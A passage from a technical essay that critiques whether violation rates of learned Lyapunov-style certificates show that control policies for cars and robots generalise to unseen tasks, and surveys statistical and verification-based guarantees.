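| Unseen tasks solved, out of 15 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Violation rate | 8% | 6% | 4% | 95% | 90% | 85% |

The ordinary correlation coefficient is −0.98, which is nearly perfect. But within both the group of three good policies and the group of three bad ones, the policy that solves the most tasks has the highest violation rate. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the policies, is much weaker at −0.54. The published comparisons probably contain groups like these, since ARS and PPO fail everywhere and GenRL and VariBAD do well without obstacles. A developer rarely needs a certificate to tell a good policy from a bad one, and has more difficulty choosing between two policies that both seem to work.

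The small number of tasks makes fine distinctions even harder. On the two arms, a policy can solve only zero to six unseen tasks, so some of the ten algorithms must tie. Even six out of six is compatible with a success rate of 61% on a larger pool of similar tasks. It is also unclear whether a count such as 2/15 is a rounded average of the ten repetitions, the best result or the result of one repetition.

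With obstacles, the scoring itself creates part of the correlation. A collision makes the policy fail the task and also turns every later step into a violation, so task failures and violations would correlate to some extent even if the certificate's values were random. A simple control would be to count only the steps after collisions, without using the certificate. If that count ranked the policies equally well, the network would add nothing to the comparison.

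The comparisons without obstacles avoid this problem, but the workshop version has another. In the metrics section, Subramanian and colleagues define a solved task as one in which the run reaches the goal. When they explain the bars, however, they write that a task "passed" if its violation rate was low enough, and they do not give the threshold. Under the second definition, the 15/15 result is not independent of the 4.83% violation rate, so the two figures together are not evidence that fewer violations mean more goals reached. The 2026 paper removes this circularity by counting the unseen tasks each policy solves, so its obstacle-free results are the best evidence for the correlation.

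A more informative analysis would use single runs instead of averages. If each repetition includes one run per task, ten algorithms, fifteen tasks and ten repetitions give 1,500 runs for each car family. One could pair a run that reached the goal with one that failed on the same task, and check how often the failed run has the higher violation rate. An uninformative certificate would rank about half of the pairs correctly. The strictest version would compare only runs from the same algorithm, so that differences between algorithms could not explain a good result.

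## What a violation count says about the run it was counted on

What we can conclude about a single run from its violation rate depends mainly on how long the run lasts and how large its violations are. A correlation across policies does not settle this. Below, $V$ is the certificate's value on the task at hand, $s_0$ is the run's first state and $\varepsilon$ is the margin.

### Runs without violations

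If a run lasts longer than $V(s_0)/\varepsilon$ steps and a tester finds no violations on it, the run must have reached its goal, because otherwise the value of $V$ would have fallen below 0. This holds regardless of how $V$ was obtained, even if it is a network with random weights, because the argument uses only the values along this one run. However, a random network will almost certainly produce violations.

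A run with no violations is also safe, because a step into an unsafe state always breaks one of the conditions, whatever value the certificate gives that state.

This proof is of limited use because a tester who can count violations correctly already knows whether the run reached the goal. The decrease condition applies only until the run reaches the goal, so the tester has to know which states are goal states before counting.

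A run can meet every condition and still miss the goal if it ends too soon. If $V(s_0)$ is 60 and the margin is 1, meaning the value must fall by at least 1 per step, the value can fall to 30 over a 30-step episode while the car is still far from its goal.

This is the normal case because the values must also fall from task to task. With 20-step drives and the same margin for all twenty car tasks, the value at the start of task 5, the first unseen task, must exceed $300\varepsilon$, and even at the start of the second-last task it must exceed $40\varepsilon$. In a 30-step episode, zero violations can therefore guarantee arrival only on the last of the fifteen unseen tasks.

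Giving each task its own floor would solve this. Let $f$ be the lowest value of $V$ in the task's goal region. If the tester also counts any drop below $f$ before arrival as a violation, the bound becomes $(V(s_0) - f)/\varepsilon$. For task 5, where $V$ is $302\varepsilon$ at the start and $281\varepsilon$ at the goal, the bound falls from 302 steps to 21. Subramanian and colleagues use 0 as the floor for every task.

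All of this holds only if the tester checks that each fall is at least as large as the margin. If any fall counts as progress, a run of any length can pass without reaching the goal, because its falls can keep shrinking, as the halving car's do.

### Violations on a run that arrives

A policy can break the decrease condition even when it reaches its goal by a sound route, if the demonstrations did not contain that route, as with the car that drives sideways first. Those violations are false alarms, because they show that this particular function does not prove the run's success but don't show a fault in the run.

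In *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, Chang and Gao (2021) trained policies to hold a pendulum upright and mapped violations, the states at which a candidate Lyapunov function did not decrease fast enough. They tested two functions on the same policy. Within a suitable region, a network trained alongside the policy had violations only in a few small spots near the centre. A standard quadratic function, taken from a simplified linear model of the pendulum, had violations too extensive to establish stability. Because the policy was the same, the difference came from the function. A policy trained with a competing method brought the pendulum upright in every sampled run, although its own function also had violations.

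The gap between violations and failures can be large. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) examines a policy that flies a delivery drone among 1,024 other drones. Its barrier function is high where the drone is safe and must not fall too quickly. The drone was outside the unsafe region 93.99% of the time, but the limit on how quickly the barrier value may fall was met only 45.38% of the time, so that condition failed about nine times as often as the drone was unsafe. A second policy, which steers a ship among 32 others, was safe nearly all the time, but its barrier function met its conditions much less often.

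Barrier functions concern safety rather than arrival, so these figures don't carry over directly to the car, but they show that a trained certificate can reject more than half of a policy's behaviour even when the policy mostly works. The multi-step condition of Long and colleagues would remove some false alarms, because it allows the certificate's value to rise if a later fall makes up for it. For a car that drives sideways for eight steps, the condition would have to span more than eight steps.

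### A low rate without arrival

A run that never reaches the goal can also have a low violation rate. Suppose a policy keeps driving a car round a closed circuit of 20 states that doesn't include the goal. The certificate gives these states the values 20 down to 1 in driving order, and the margin is 1. On nineteen of the twenty steps in a lap, the value falls by exactly 1, which meets the margin. On the last step it rises from 1 back to 20, which is the lap's only violation. The violation rate is therefore 5% over any number of full laps.

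A short recording makes this policy look even better. In a 30-step episode that starts at value 20, only one step is a violation, a rate of 3.3%. Subramanian and colleagues report a rate of 4.83% in the workshop version of their paper for a policy that passed all fifteen unseen tasks, so by violation rate alone, the policy that makes the car circle forever would rank higher.

A loop of 1,000 states would lower the violation rate to 0.1%, so no rate above zero is low enough by itself to show that a policy will reach its goal.

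What the rate leaves out is how much progress each violation undoes. Let $M$ be the most by which the value rises at any violation. Suppose a run has gone $n$ steps without arriving, and a share $r$ of those steps are violations. The other steps each lower the value by at least $\varepsilon$, so

$$0 \le V(s_n) \le V(s_0) - (1-r)\,n\,\varepsilon + r\,n\,M.$$

Rearranging gives

$$n\,\big((1-r)\varepsilon - rM\big) \le V(s_0).$$

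If the bracket is positive, $n$ cannot grow without limit. The bracket is positive exactly when

$$r < \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + M},$$

and a run whose rate stays at or below such an $r$ must then arrive within

$$\frac{V(s_0)}{(1-r)\varepsilon - rM}$$

steps. With no violations this is the familiar bound $V(s_0)/\varepsilon$.

In the loop, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $M$ is 19, so the threshold is 1/20. The loop's violation rate is 5%, exactly equal to the threshold, which shows that the threshold can't be raised. The following table uses a starting value of 20 and a margin of 1.

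| Largest rise $M$ | Rate must stay below | Steps within which a run with a 5% rate must arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 21 |
| 1 | 50% | 22 |
| 3 | 25% | 25 |
| 9 | 10% | 40 |
| 19 | 5% | No bound |

The same 5% violation rate can therefore guarantee that a run reaches its goal within a 30-step episode or allow it to circle forever. The published score cannot distinguish these cases because it counts violations but ignores their size.

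The training loss does measure size, and its second line leads to a sharper bound. Define the shortfall at step $t$ as the hinge term for that step:

$$e_t = \max\{0,\; V(s_{t+1}) + \varepsilon - V(s_t)\}.$$

Each step changes the value by at most $-\varepsilon + e_t$. Adding up $n$ steps before arrival gives

$$n\,\varepsilon \le V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} e_t.$$

A run must have reached its goal if its number of steps times the margin exceeds its starting value plus its total shortfall. This test doesn't require an estimate of $M$, and many tiny violations now count for less than one large one. Each lap of the loop takes 20 steps and adds 20 to the total shortfall, so both sides of the inequality grow at the same rate and it never guarantees arrival. Reporting the total shortfall next to the violation rate would take no extra work, since the tester computes the same values for both.

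Both bounds assume that no value before arrival is negative, which the tester has to check at every state when there are obstacles.

### Almost Lyapunov functions

The control theory paper *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky, 2018) proves that a system can still approach its target when its certificate function falls in most places but rises in others, provided the regions where it rises are small enough. The theorem requires much more than a low violation rate.

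It concerns systems that move continuously. The state $x$ moves with velocity $f(x)$, and $\dot V(x)$ is the rate at which $V$ changes along the motion. $V$ is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The theorem looks at the region $D$ between two levels of the function, where $c_1 \le V(x) \le c_2$, so $D$ surrounds the target but does not include it. There are four main assumptions:

- The velocity and the slope of $V$ change at a limited rate from point to point.
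- The velocity is not zero anywhere in $D$.
- For some $a > 0$, the function falls faster than $aV$ everywhere in $D$ except in certain bad regions, and each connected bad region has a volume of at most $v$.
- The function never rises as fast as $a c_1$ anywhere in $D$.

If $v$ is below a limit that depends on the system, every run that starts slightly inside the outer level stays within it. After a finite time, the run also stays near or below the inner level. Such runs are therefore guaranteed to converge to a small neighbourhood of the target, and the margins needed at both levels shrink to zero as $v$ does.

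Outside the bad regions, the function falls at a rate of more than $ac_1$, so the last assumption means that its fastest rise is slower than its slowest fall outside those regions. In the step-by-step bound, this corresponds to $M < \varepsilon$, which puts the threshold for the violation rate above 50%. The 20-state loop is far from meeting this condition, because its single rise is 19 times the margin.

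The proof shows that a run cannot stay in a small bad region for long. If $V$ is rising at some point, or falling much too slowly, then all points within some fixed distance are also in the bad region, because $\dot V$ cannot change abruptly. As the run continues, a disc of that radius, perpendicular to the path, sweeps out a tube inside the bad region. The tube's volume is its cross-section times its length and cannot exceed $v$, so its length is limited. Since the state always moves at some minimum speed, the time is limited too.

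The run enters and leaves each bad region with $V$ falling. In the short time between, $\dot V$ can become positive, but not for long enough to produce a net increase in $V$. $V$ therefore falls over each complete passage, however many bad regions the run passes through. Liu and colleagues also show that a path with a minimum speed and a smooth velocity cannot curl tightly enough to sweep the same volume repeatedly.

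The assumption that motion never stops is essential. If the velocity were zero at some point in a bad region, a run that started there would never leave. This happens when a car stalls short of its goal or is in a collision state it can't escape.

Their worked example shows how small the theorem requires the bad regions to be. A point in the plane spirals towards the origin, and $V$ is its squared distance from the origin. In a disc of radius 0.01 centred 0.8 from the origin, the inward pull weakens, and near the centre of the disc the point moves outward. The region $D$ is the ring between distances 0.7 and 1. The disc has an area of about $3.14 \times 10^{-4}$, just below the limit of $3.86 \times 10^{-4}$, so the theorem shows that the point gets to within about 0.704 of the origin. (The paper gives the limit as $3.95 \times 10^{-4}$, the larger of two numbers, but under its own definition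 the limit is the smaller.) The limit is about 0.024% of the ring's area. Liu and colleagues call it rather conservative, so larger bad regions may well be harmless, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

### Why a rate along runs is not enough

A violation rate is the share of visited states where a violation occurs, while the theorem requires the volume of each bad region. The rate can be high because a policy spends half its time in a tiny bad region, and it may be low despite a huge bad region if the few recorded runs all miss it.

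Chang and Gao applied the theorem by laying a grid over the whole region. They chose its spacing according to how quickly $\dot V$ can change, checked the centre of each cell and marked the cells that failed. A pendulum has only two state variables, so the grid is manageable. For the car, even 50 points per variable make 6.25 million cells for each task, while fifteen 30-step drives cover about 450 states. A tester would also need a reliable limit on how quickly the trained certificate's output can change. If the certificate uses its memory, its value depends on more than the current state, so the theorem does not apply.

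Liu and colleagues also mention random sampling. If a tester draws states at random from the whole region, the share that are violations estimates the bad set's share of the region. Showing at 95% confidence that the bad set makes up less than 0.024% of a region would take about 12,000 random states with no violations. The states along a policy's runs are not a random sample of the region, because the policy determines which states it visits.

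In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) prove a theorem from whole runs under different assumptions. They start from the probability that a new run breaks the certificate's condition at least once. They draw starting states uniformly from a known set and assume that runs that start close together stay close. If only a small share of starts are bad, meaning their runs break the condition, every bad start has a good one nearby. The two runs stay close, so if the certificate is smooth, its value must fall along the bad run at nearly the required rate, except near the target. The certificate therefore works everywhere the runs go except in a ball around the target, which shrinks as the share of bad starts falls. Boffi and colleagues describe the result as conceptually similar to that of Liu and colleagues, with a much simpler proof.

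Boffi and colleagues measure error as the share of runs that contain at least one violation. The share of states that are violations does not determine this error. For example, a 5% violation rate over 20-step runs can mean that every run has one violation, which makes the error 100%. It can also mean that one run in twenty consists entirely of violations and the rest have none, which makes the error 5%.

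They tested this measure on a simulated four-legged robot that recovers its stance after a random push. With 50,000 training runs, the typical upper estimate was that 1.11% of new runs would break the decrease condition at one or more of 199 steps. In their analysis, halving the radius of the excluded ball requires $2^{2p}$ times as many training runs, where $p$ is the number of state variables. That is 256 times as many for the car's four variables and 65,536 times as many for the eight of Fetch-Reach. They consider this growth unavoidable without further assumptions about the system.

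The assumption about nearby runs is also doubtful when a car has an obstacle in its way. Two cars that start side by side may pass it on opposite sides, in which case a good run next to a bad one proves little.

### Does a finished run need a certificate?

The recording of a finished run already shows whether the car reached its goal. The violation count adds nothing on that question, because it either agrees with the recording or is wrong, and the tester needs the recorded outcome to count violations. A certificate is therefore worth training only if it gives other information.

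A violation count could give partial credit to a run that ends before the car reaches the goal. A good certificate would keep falling for a slow car that runs out of time, but rise at least once per lap for a car that circles forever. This is useful because, apart from collisions, a finite run can confirm success but not failure. However, the violation rate is an unreliable measure of progress, since a car in the 20-state loop can score better than a slow car that makes one sensible detour. In a simulator, it is simpler to run the episode for 100 steps instead of 30, which confirms that the slow car reaches the goal. Partial credit is more useful on hardware, where extra steps take time, and on routes around obstacles, where the straight-line distance to the goal is misleading.

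A certificate might also warn of a problem before the run ends. Yu and colleagues argue this for their monitors, which are programs that watch a system as it runs. A plain monitor reports a collision only after it has happened, although someone driving fast towards a wall can predict the crash. A plain monitor also cannot check properties such as convergence, because a finite run is not enough to determine whether they hold.

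One of Yu and colleagues' monitors computes how soon the drone could reach the unsafe region, and how soon it could reach the region where the barrier function is negative, if it accelerated towards each as hard as physically possible. In the plotted runs, the estimate for the barrier function turned negative before the estimate for the unsafe region did. This is expected, because a correct barrier function is negative at every unsafe state and usually at some states around them. The plots do not show how often a warning is followed by a real collision. The monitor also predicted more violations of the condition on how quickly the barrier value may fall than of the other conditions, and Yu and colleagues regard violations of that condition as less serious.

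The certificates of Subramanian and colleagues are least likely to give early warning of a collision, because their training loss also trains the values to fall as a car heads into an obstacle. They are more likely to warn that a car has stalled or turned back, even without examples of either in training.

Subramanian emphasises the remaining possibility, that violations show where generalisation breaks down. But the step where a violation occurs may not have caused the failure. In the loop, for example, any function of the state must fail to fall at least once per lap, but another certificate could give the value 20 to any of the twenty states and count down from there. This would move the violation to a different step without changing the policy's behaviour. In this case the violation is good evidence that something is wrong, but its position depends on the choice of certificate.

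A tester can use a simulator to check whether flagged steps affect the outcome of a run. Because the dynamics are deterministic, the tester can replay a failed run up to a flagged step, substitute the planner's action for that one step, and let the policy continue. The tester can then do the same at unflagged steps for comparison. If clearly more runs succeed after changes at flagged steps, the flags mark decisions that affect the outcome. Neither version of the paper includes such a test, so its claim to locate faults is based on what the certificate's conditions mean rather than on measurements.

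Subramanian and colleagues also present their method as a response to the burden of testing on many new tasks, but their experiments do not test whether it needs fewer tasks. They always compute the violation rate on all the unseen tasks used to count successes. A direct test would be to compute the violation rates on three of the fifteen car tasks and use them to predict how many of the other twelve each policy solves. These predictions could then be compared with predictions based on the number of successes on the same three tasks. That number can only range from zero to three, so many policies would tie, and a certificate that measures progress well should easily predict better.

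## From the tasks tested to the tasks not tested

To predict how a policy will do on untested tasks, a tester has to assume something about how those tasks relate to the tested ones. Testers usually assume that the tested tasks are a random sample of all the tasks that matter. In an inductive family, the tested tasks are the next few in a sequence, so the random-sample calculation no longer applies.

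### Tasks drawn at random

Suppose a policy fails on a share $p$ of all tasks, and a tester draws $n$ of them independently from one distribution. The policy solves each drawn task with probability $1-p$, so it solves all $n$ with probability $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the less likely a perfect result becomes. The probability of a perfect result drops to 5% when

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

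This value of $p$ is an upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. If the true failure rate were higher, $n$ successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Tasks drawn, all solved | Failure rate is at most |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For large $n$ the bound is close to $3/n$. The rows for 6 and 15 match the numbers of unseen tasks for the robot arms and the cars, so a policy that succeeded on all of those tasks could still have a substantial failure rate. If the policy fails on some of the drawn tasks, the tester solves a similar equation, using the probability of that many failures or fewer. One failure in 15 tasks raises the bound from 18% to 28%.

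Comparing many policies weakens the bound further. If a tester tries ten policies and picks one that solved all fifteen tasks, any bad policy among the ten had a chance to pass by luck. Replacing 0.05 with 0.005 in the formula corrects for this, and the bound becomes 30%.

The tested tasks must also have played no part in training. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) describes this as the main drawback of the test-set approach, since every task kept for testing leaves one fewer for training.

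The same formula works for certificate violations if the tester treats each task as one draw and records only whether its run broke any condition. Treating each state as a draw would make the formula invalid, because the states in a run depend on one another.

### Tasks taken in order

Subramanian and colleagues test the car on tasks 5 to 19, which directly follow the training tasks. They did not draw these tasks at random from a set that includes task 35, so a tester cannot rely on random sampling to extend the results to that task.

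The bound fails badly for the corridor policy with a fault at position 40. The policy solves all fifteen test tasks, so the formula gives a failure rate of at most 18%, but the policy fails on task 35 and every later task. If the tester had instead drawn fifteen tasks at random from tasks 5 to 104, seventy of which expose the fault, the chance of missing it would have been about one in seventy million.

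One remedy is to decide in advance which range of tasks the policy has to handle and sample from that range. In a simulator, this takes no more work than testing the next fifteen tasks. The result holds only for the chosen range, but a range is necessary because no distribution gives every task in an endless sequence the same chance. Random sampling can also miss rarer faults. A policy that fails only on tasks 95 to 104 would pass fifteen random draws about a fifth of the time, which is consistent with the 18% bound.

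Testing one well-chosen task can sometimes prove more than testing any random sample. In the corridor, a run on task 104 starts at position 109 and passes through the starting positions of tasks 0 to 103. The policy's action depends only on position, so one success on task 104 proves success on all of those tasks. This argument holds only if the policy and the goal are the same in every task. It fails for GenRL, which computes a different policy for each task, and for cars whose new starting positions lie to the side of the old routes.

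### Two extrapolations at once

A success count on task 12 tests how well the policy extrapolates. The violation rate on task 12 also depends on how well the certificate extrapolates, because the certificate, like the policy, was trained only up to task 4. Judging the policy by the violation rate therefore requires the extra assumption that the certificate extrapolates to task 12.

Suppose the goal moves left with each task, but the certificate has learned to base its values on the distance to task 4's goal in every task. On task 12, it will rank a policy that wrongly drives to the old goal above one that drives to the correct goal, because the first produces steadily falling values and the second produces violations as soon as it moves away from the old goal.

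There are two reasons to expect trouble of this sort at high task numbers. As the earlier sum over tasks showed, a certificate with a fixed margin can fall between tasks only a limited number of times. In an LSTM, large inputs also push the units towards the ends of their range, so the values for one late task may hardly differ from those for the next. How soon this happens depends on how the inputs are scaled.

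Subramanian and colleagues list as a limitation that the method assumes demonstrations representative of the wider set of tasks. The first five tasks of a sequence are representative only if the later ones require the same kind of behaviour. In GenRL's family with two waypoints, the later tasks require different behaviour because the right route changes at task 5.

One way to separate the two sources of error is to run the planner on the test tasks too and score its successful runs with the certificate, by task number. If those runs have almost no violations up to task 9 and many from task 10 onwards, the certificate is unreliable on the later tasks, and violations there are weak evidence about any policy. This check requires a planner that can solve the test tasks, and it can't show whether the certificate is reliable beyond the last task the planner has attempted.

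### What the existing guarantees cover

Several methods give guarantees about cases outside the training data. Those described below all rely on independent samples from a fixed distribution, but they differ in what they sample.

*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) addresses the question of unseen tasks most directly. It treats each environment, with its own states, dynamics and rewards, as one draw from a distribution. Its algorithms train on a set of available environments and give a probabilistic guarantee that the agent will behave safely in new ones from the same distribution. The user defines what counts as safe, so a developer could presumably count failing to park as unsafe. The multi-task guarantee from 2026, which combines performance bounds for several sampled tasks, also covers new environments, but neither guarantee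 covers the next environment in a sequence that keeps changing in one direction.

Boffi and colleagues sample only starting states, so their guarantee covers new runs of the same system. For a certificate with $k$ adjustable parameters trained on $n$ runs, their bound on the share of new runs that violate the certificate's condition shrinks roughly as $k/n$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The bound applies only if the certificate meets its condition by a margin on every training run.

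The car's LSTM has about 13,000 weights. Even if we ignore the constants and logarithms, a bound of this form stays above 100% until there are more than 13,000 training runs. A separate set of test runs gives much more useful numbers. For the four-legged robot, the typical upper estimate of 1.11% came from 10,000 additional runs. When Boffi and colleagues instead set aside a tenth of the 50,000 training runs for the check, the estimate rose to 1.99%.

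A short calculation shows why their guarantee for the state space weakens as the number of state variables grows. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the starting region is bad, the largest ball that the bad starts can fill has a limited radius. When the starting region is itself a ball of radius 1 in $p$ dimensions, that radius is

$$r = \varepsilon^{1/p}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, this gives 0.1 in two dimensions, 0.32 in four and 0.56 in eight. So with the car's four state variables, a certificate that fails on 1% of starts could fail at every start in a ball almost a third as wide as the whole region.

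*Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) also bounds the probability that a certificate fails on a new run of one system. The bound depends on how many of the training runs affected the resulting certificate, not on the number of weights in the network.

Suppose, as a simpler case, that a developer records the length of the longest of 1,000 independent runs. The other 999 runs could be discarded without changing the result. A new run changes it only if it is longer than all the others, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,001, because each run is equally likely to be the longest. If the result depended on 20 of the runs, the chance would be about 20 in 1,001. Rickard and colleagues call a subset of runs a compression set if the training algorithm would produce exactly the same certificate from it as from all the runs. A new run that breaks the certificate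 would have changed the outcome of training, so a small compression set means that such runs are rare. The paper's theorem, which comes from a body of statistical theory called the scenario approach, bounds the probability that a new run will break the certificate, at a chosen confidence level.

Their certificates for reaching a goal also include a deadline. At each step, the value must fall by more than the total required drop divided by the number of steps allowed. A run with no violations therefore reaches the goal by the deadline, which avoids the problem of runs that end before a guarantee takes effect.

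They tested the method with 1,000 runs at 99.999% confidence and compared it with counting how many runs had the property.

| Property | Bound from the certificate | Bound from counting |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Stays safe | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Reaches the goal and stays safe | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Stays safe, when some runs do not | 38.7% | 3.8% |

The 1.1% comes from the formula at the start of this section, with 0.00001 in place of 0.05 and $n = 1{,}000$. Training the certificate for reaching the goal took more than four hours on average, while counting took about 2.5 seconds. In the last row, about 1.3% of runs were actually unsafe. The certificate's bound is so loose there because training discards runs it cannot fit and adds each one to the compression set.

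Rickard and colleagues acknowledge that direct counting is a valid alternative for anyone who wants only the probability of failure. They value the certificate for its own sake and hope to use it to design controllers. Their acknowledgement is a fairly strong argument for counting successes first when evaluating policies.

Stronger guarantees from samples are possible, but the number of samples needed grows very quickly with the number of state variables. Rickard and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that aims to show safety from every start rather than most. The earlier method needed 257,149 samples for a motor with two state variables. On a system with four, as many as the car has, even $10^{19}$ samples gave a confidence of only $10^{-30}$, which is useless. Their own method bounded the risk on the four-variable system at about 2% with 1,000 runs.

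*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the scenario approach leaves a residual risk even when nothing about the system is random. The uncertainty comes from the choice of samples. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies the approach to randomly sampled states instead of whole runs, and notes that under its theorem the certificate could still fail on a small set of states.

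| Method | What is drawn at random | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting successes on random tasks | Tasks | New tasks |
| Kostas and colleagues | Environments | New environments |
| Boffi and colleagues | Starting states | New runs of the same system |
| Rickard and colleagues | Starting states | New runs of the same system |
| *Training with Hard Constraints* | States | Most states of the same system |

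A guarantee for new runs can also cover new tasks if we treat the task number as part of the state. The number stays constant during a run, so the family of tasks becomes a single system, and each new task is another starting state. A developer could then draw a task at random, draw a starting state for it, and apply the theory of Boffi and colleagues or of Rickard and colleagues to the resulting runs.

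In the car experiments, the training tasks are the first five in order rather than a random sample, so a bound would cover only new runs on tasks 0 to 4. The demonstrations also come from a planner, so a bound for a certificate trained on them would apply to further runs by the planner, whereas the tester wants to score runs by other policies.

### Structure as a reason to extrapolate

The other basis for a prediction is knowing how the tasks relate to one another. A driver who can get from any junction to the next can cross a city without having practised the whole route. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) works out when this reasoning holds for a learned policy that receives its goal as an input.

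They measure how far a goal $g$ is from a state $s$ with a quasimetric $d(s,g)$. This is a distance that is zero from a state to itself, positive otherwise, and satisfies the triangle inequality

$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g)$$

for every intermediate state $w$. Unlike an ordinary distance, it may differ between the two directions, as it does on a one-way street. A policy generalises over the horizon if being optimal for all pairs of states closer than some distance $c$ implies being optimal for all pairs, however far apart.

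Planning invariance makes this possible. A policy is planning invariant if it takes the same action when given a distant goal as when given a suitable waypoint on the way there. Suppose such a policy is optimal for every goal closer than $c$. A best route to a goal up to $2c$ away contains a waypoint closer than $c$. The policy takes the same action for the goal as for that waypoint, which it already reaches optimally. So it is optimal for goals up to $2c$ away, and by the same argument up to $4c$, $8c$ and so on.

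Without planning invariance, the conclusion can fail. Myers and colleagues construct a policy that is optimal for every goal up to $H$ steps away but takes a wrong action for one goal $H+1$ steps away, so no test on goals within $H$ steps would reveal the error.

The argument also depends on the policy succeeding on short trips everywhere, including in places reached only in the distant tasks. In the corridor, the fault at position 40 would show up on a trip of one step, from 40 to 39. But training on tasks 0 to 4 covers only positions 0 to 9, so it provides no evidence about trips near 40. Myers and colleagues' theorem covers new combinations of familiar places, and they say explicitly that they do not deal with completely unseen states.

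Real policies lose some accuracy as the distance grows. Myers and colleagues write $\eta$ for the share of the success rate that survives each doubling of the distance, and add up the success rate over all distances. Taking the trained distance as 1, the total in the worst case is

$$1 + \eta + 2\eta^2 + 4\eta^3 + \cdots$$

This total, called the policy's reach, is finite if $\eta$ is below 1/2 and infinite otherwise. A policy with infinite reach can still lose most of its success rate. With $\eta = 0.8$, the success rate after ten doublings is about 11% of what it was at the start.

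In a simple navigation task, the estimated $\eta$ was about 0.8 for CMD-1, a method whose network has the triangle inequality built in, and about 0.5 for methods using straight-line distance between learned representations. Methods with higher $\eta$ also tended to gain less from added waypoints, as expected from the theory. A policy that acts at random was the exception. It ignores the goal, so it is perfectly planning-invariant, but it also fails on nearby goals.

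They then trained two simulated robots, a four-legged one in an S-shaped maze and a humanoid, on goals up to 10 metres away. The table shows the share of the success rate that remained when the distance doubled. CRL is a comparison method with a standard network.

| Distance | Maze, CMD | Maze, CRL | Humanoid, CMD | Humanoid, CRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 to 30 m | 93% | 10% | 69% | 60% |
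| 25 to 50 m | 25% | 0% | 24% | 16% |

The built-in structure helps a lot in the maze and somewhat less for the humanoid. But $\eta$ is not constant, and falls from 100% to 25% or less in all four columns. A tester who measured it only up to 10 metres would have predicted perfect performance at any distance. The two methods also look identical at that range. Myers and colleagues report that no method generalised perfectly in a further test on open ground, with goals up to 30 metres away.

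The structural argument that applies to the car depends on whether the start moves alone or together with the goal. If the goal stays fixed and the start moves further away, the relevant property is horizon generalisation. If the start and goal move together, and there is no fixed obstacle to break the symmetry, one certificate in relative coordinates can score every task. A policy that receives only its relative position, orientation and velocity drives the same way each time it begins from the same relative start, so one success from that start shows that it will succeed from there in every task in the family.

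For policies that accept a goal as an input, the theory also suggests a quick test for when the distance grows. A tester could place the car at random points in the region that later tasks will cross, ask for short drives to nearby goals, and compare the policy's actions towards a distant goal with its actions towards waypoints along the route. Failures on the short drives would reveal a weak spot like position 40 without a full run of a later task.

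## Checking more than the sampled runs: proofs, monitors and repair

Short test drives from random starting points reveal a weak spot only if one of them passes through it. Given a policy and a candidate certificate, a verifier either proves that the certificate conditions hold at every state in a region or returns a counterexample, a state where one of them fails.

### Training against a verifier

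A verifier can work in a loop with a learner, the program that trains the certificate:

1. The learner trains a certificate on a set of sampled states.
2. The verifier searches the whole region for a state that breaks a condition.
3. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds it to the samples and trains again.
4. If no such state exists, the certificate is valid for the region and the loop ends.

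Suppose a corridor network is trained on positions 0 to 9. It outputs the correct distance up to position 12, and 12 at every position beyond that. Its training loss is zero, but a verifier searching positions 0 to 50 can return position 13, because the step from 13 to 12 doesn't lower the value. The learner adds position 13 to the samples, so the next network must also lower the value on this step.

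If the policy has the fault at position 40, no certificate exists and the loop can't end this way, so the learner has to change the policy as well. But a loop that keeps running doesn't prove that the policy is bad, because the learner may be failing to find a certificate that exists.

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, used such a loop to find polynomial Lyapunov functions. They did not have to trust the existing controller that supplied their learner's examples, because the verifier checked the final result. Subramanian and colleagues depend much more on their planner, since no later check would catch the cases its runs leave out.

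Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, brought the loop to neural networks. They trained a controller and a neural Lyapunov function together for systems that move continuously. With $\dot V$ for the rate at which $V$ changes along the motion, their verifier looks for a state $x$ such that

$$\|x\|^2 \ge \rho \quad \text{and} \quad \big(V(x) \le 0 \ \text{ or } \ \dot V(x) \ge 0\big).$$

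The first part leaves out a tiny ball around the target, where rounding errors would cause trouble. If the solver, dReal, finds no counterexample, then none exists. It may report a state as a counterexample when the state narrowly satisfies the conditions, but adding that state to the samples does no harm.

For all four systems for which Chang and colleagues give run times, checking took less than a tenth as long as learning. The largest system, a hovering aircraft, had six state variables. For this system and a balancing robot, they relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in the solver, so those two proofs are a little weaker than the others. Their controllers were almost always linear functions, which are much simpler than a typical policy network.

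For a restricted class of systems and functions, *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) proves that the loop ends after finitely many rounds, with either a valid function or a proof that the chosen class contains none. Ordinary neural network training has no such guarantee. *PolarNet* (2026) reports that neural methods commonly learn a controller together with its Lyapunov function, that several of them use this loop, and that one searches for counterexamples only approximately, by gradient descent. This speeds up training, but an approximate search can miss counterexamples, so the final check has to be complete.

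### From recorded executions to a proof

The program loop that adds 1 to $x$ while $x < y$ or $x < z$ shows how much a complete check can add. Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate their training with two recorded executions. One starts with $x$, $y$ and $z$ at 5, −3 and 10, the other at −2, 3 and −5, and each lasts five steps. On both, the loop's ranking function

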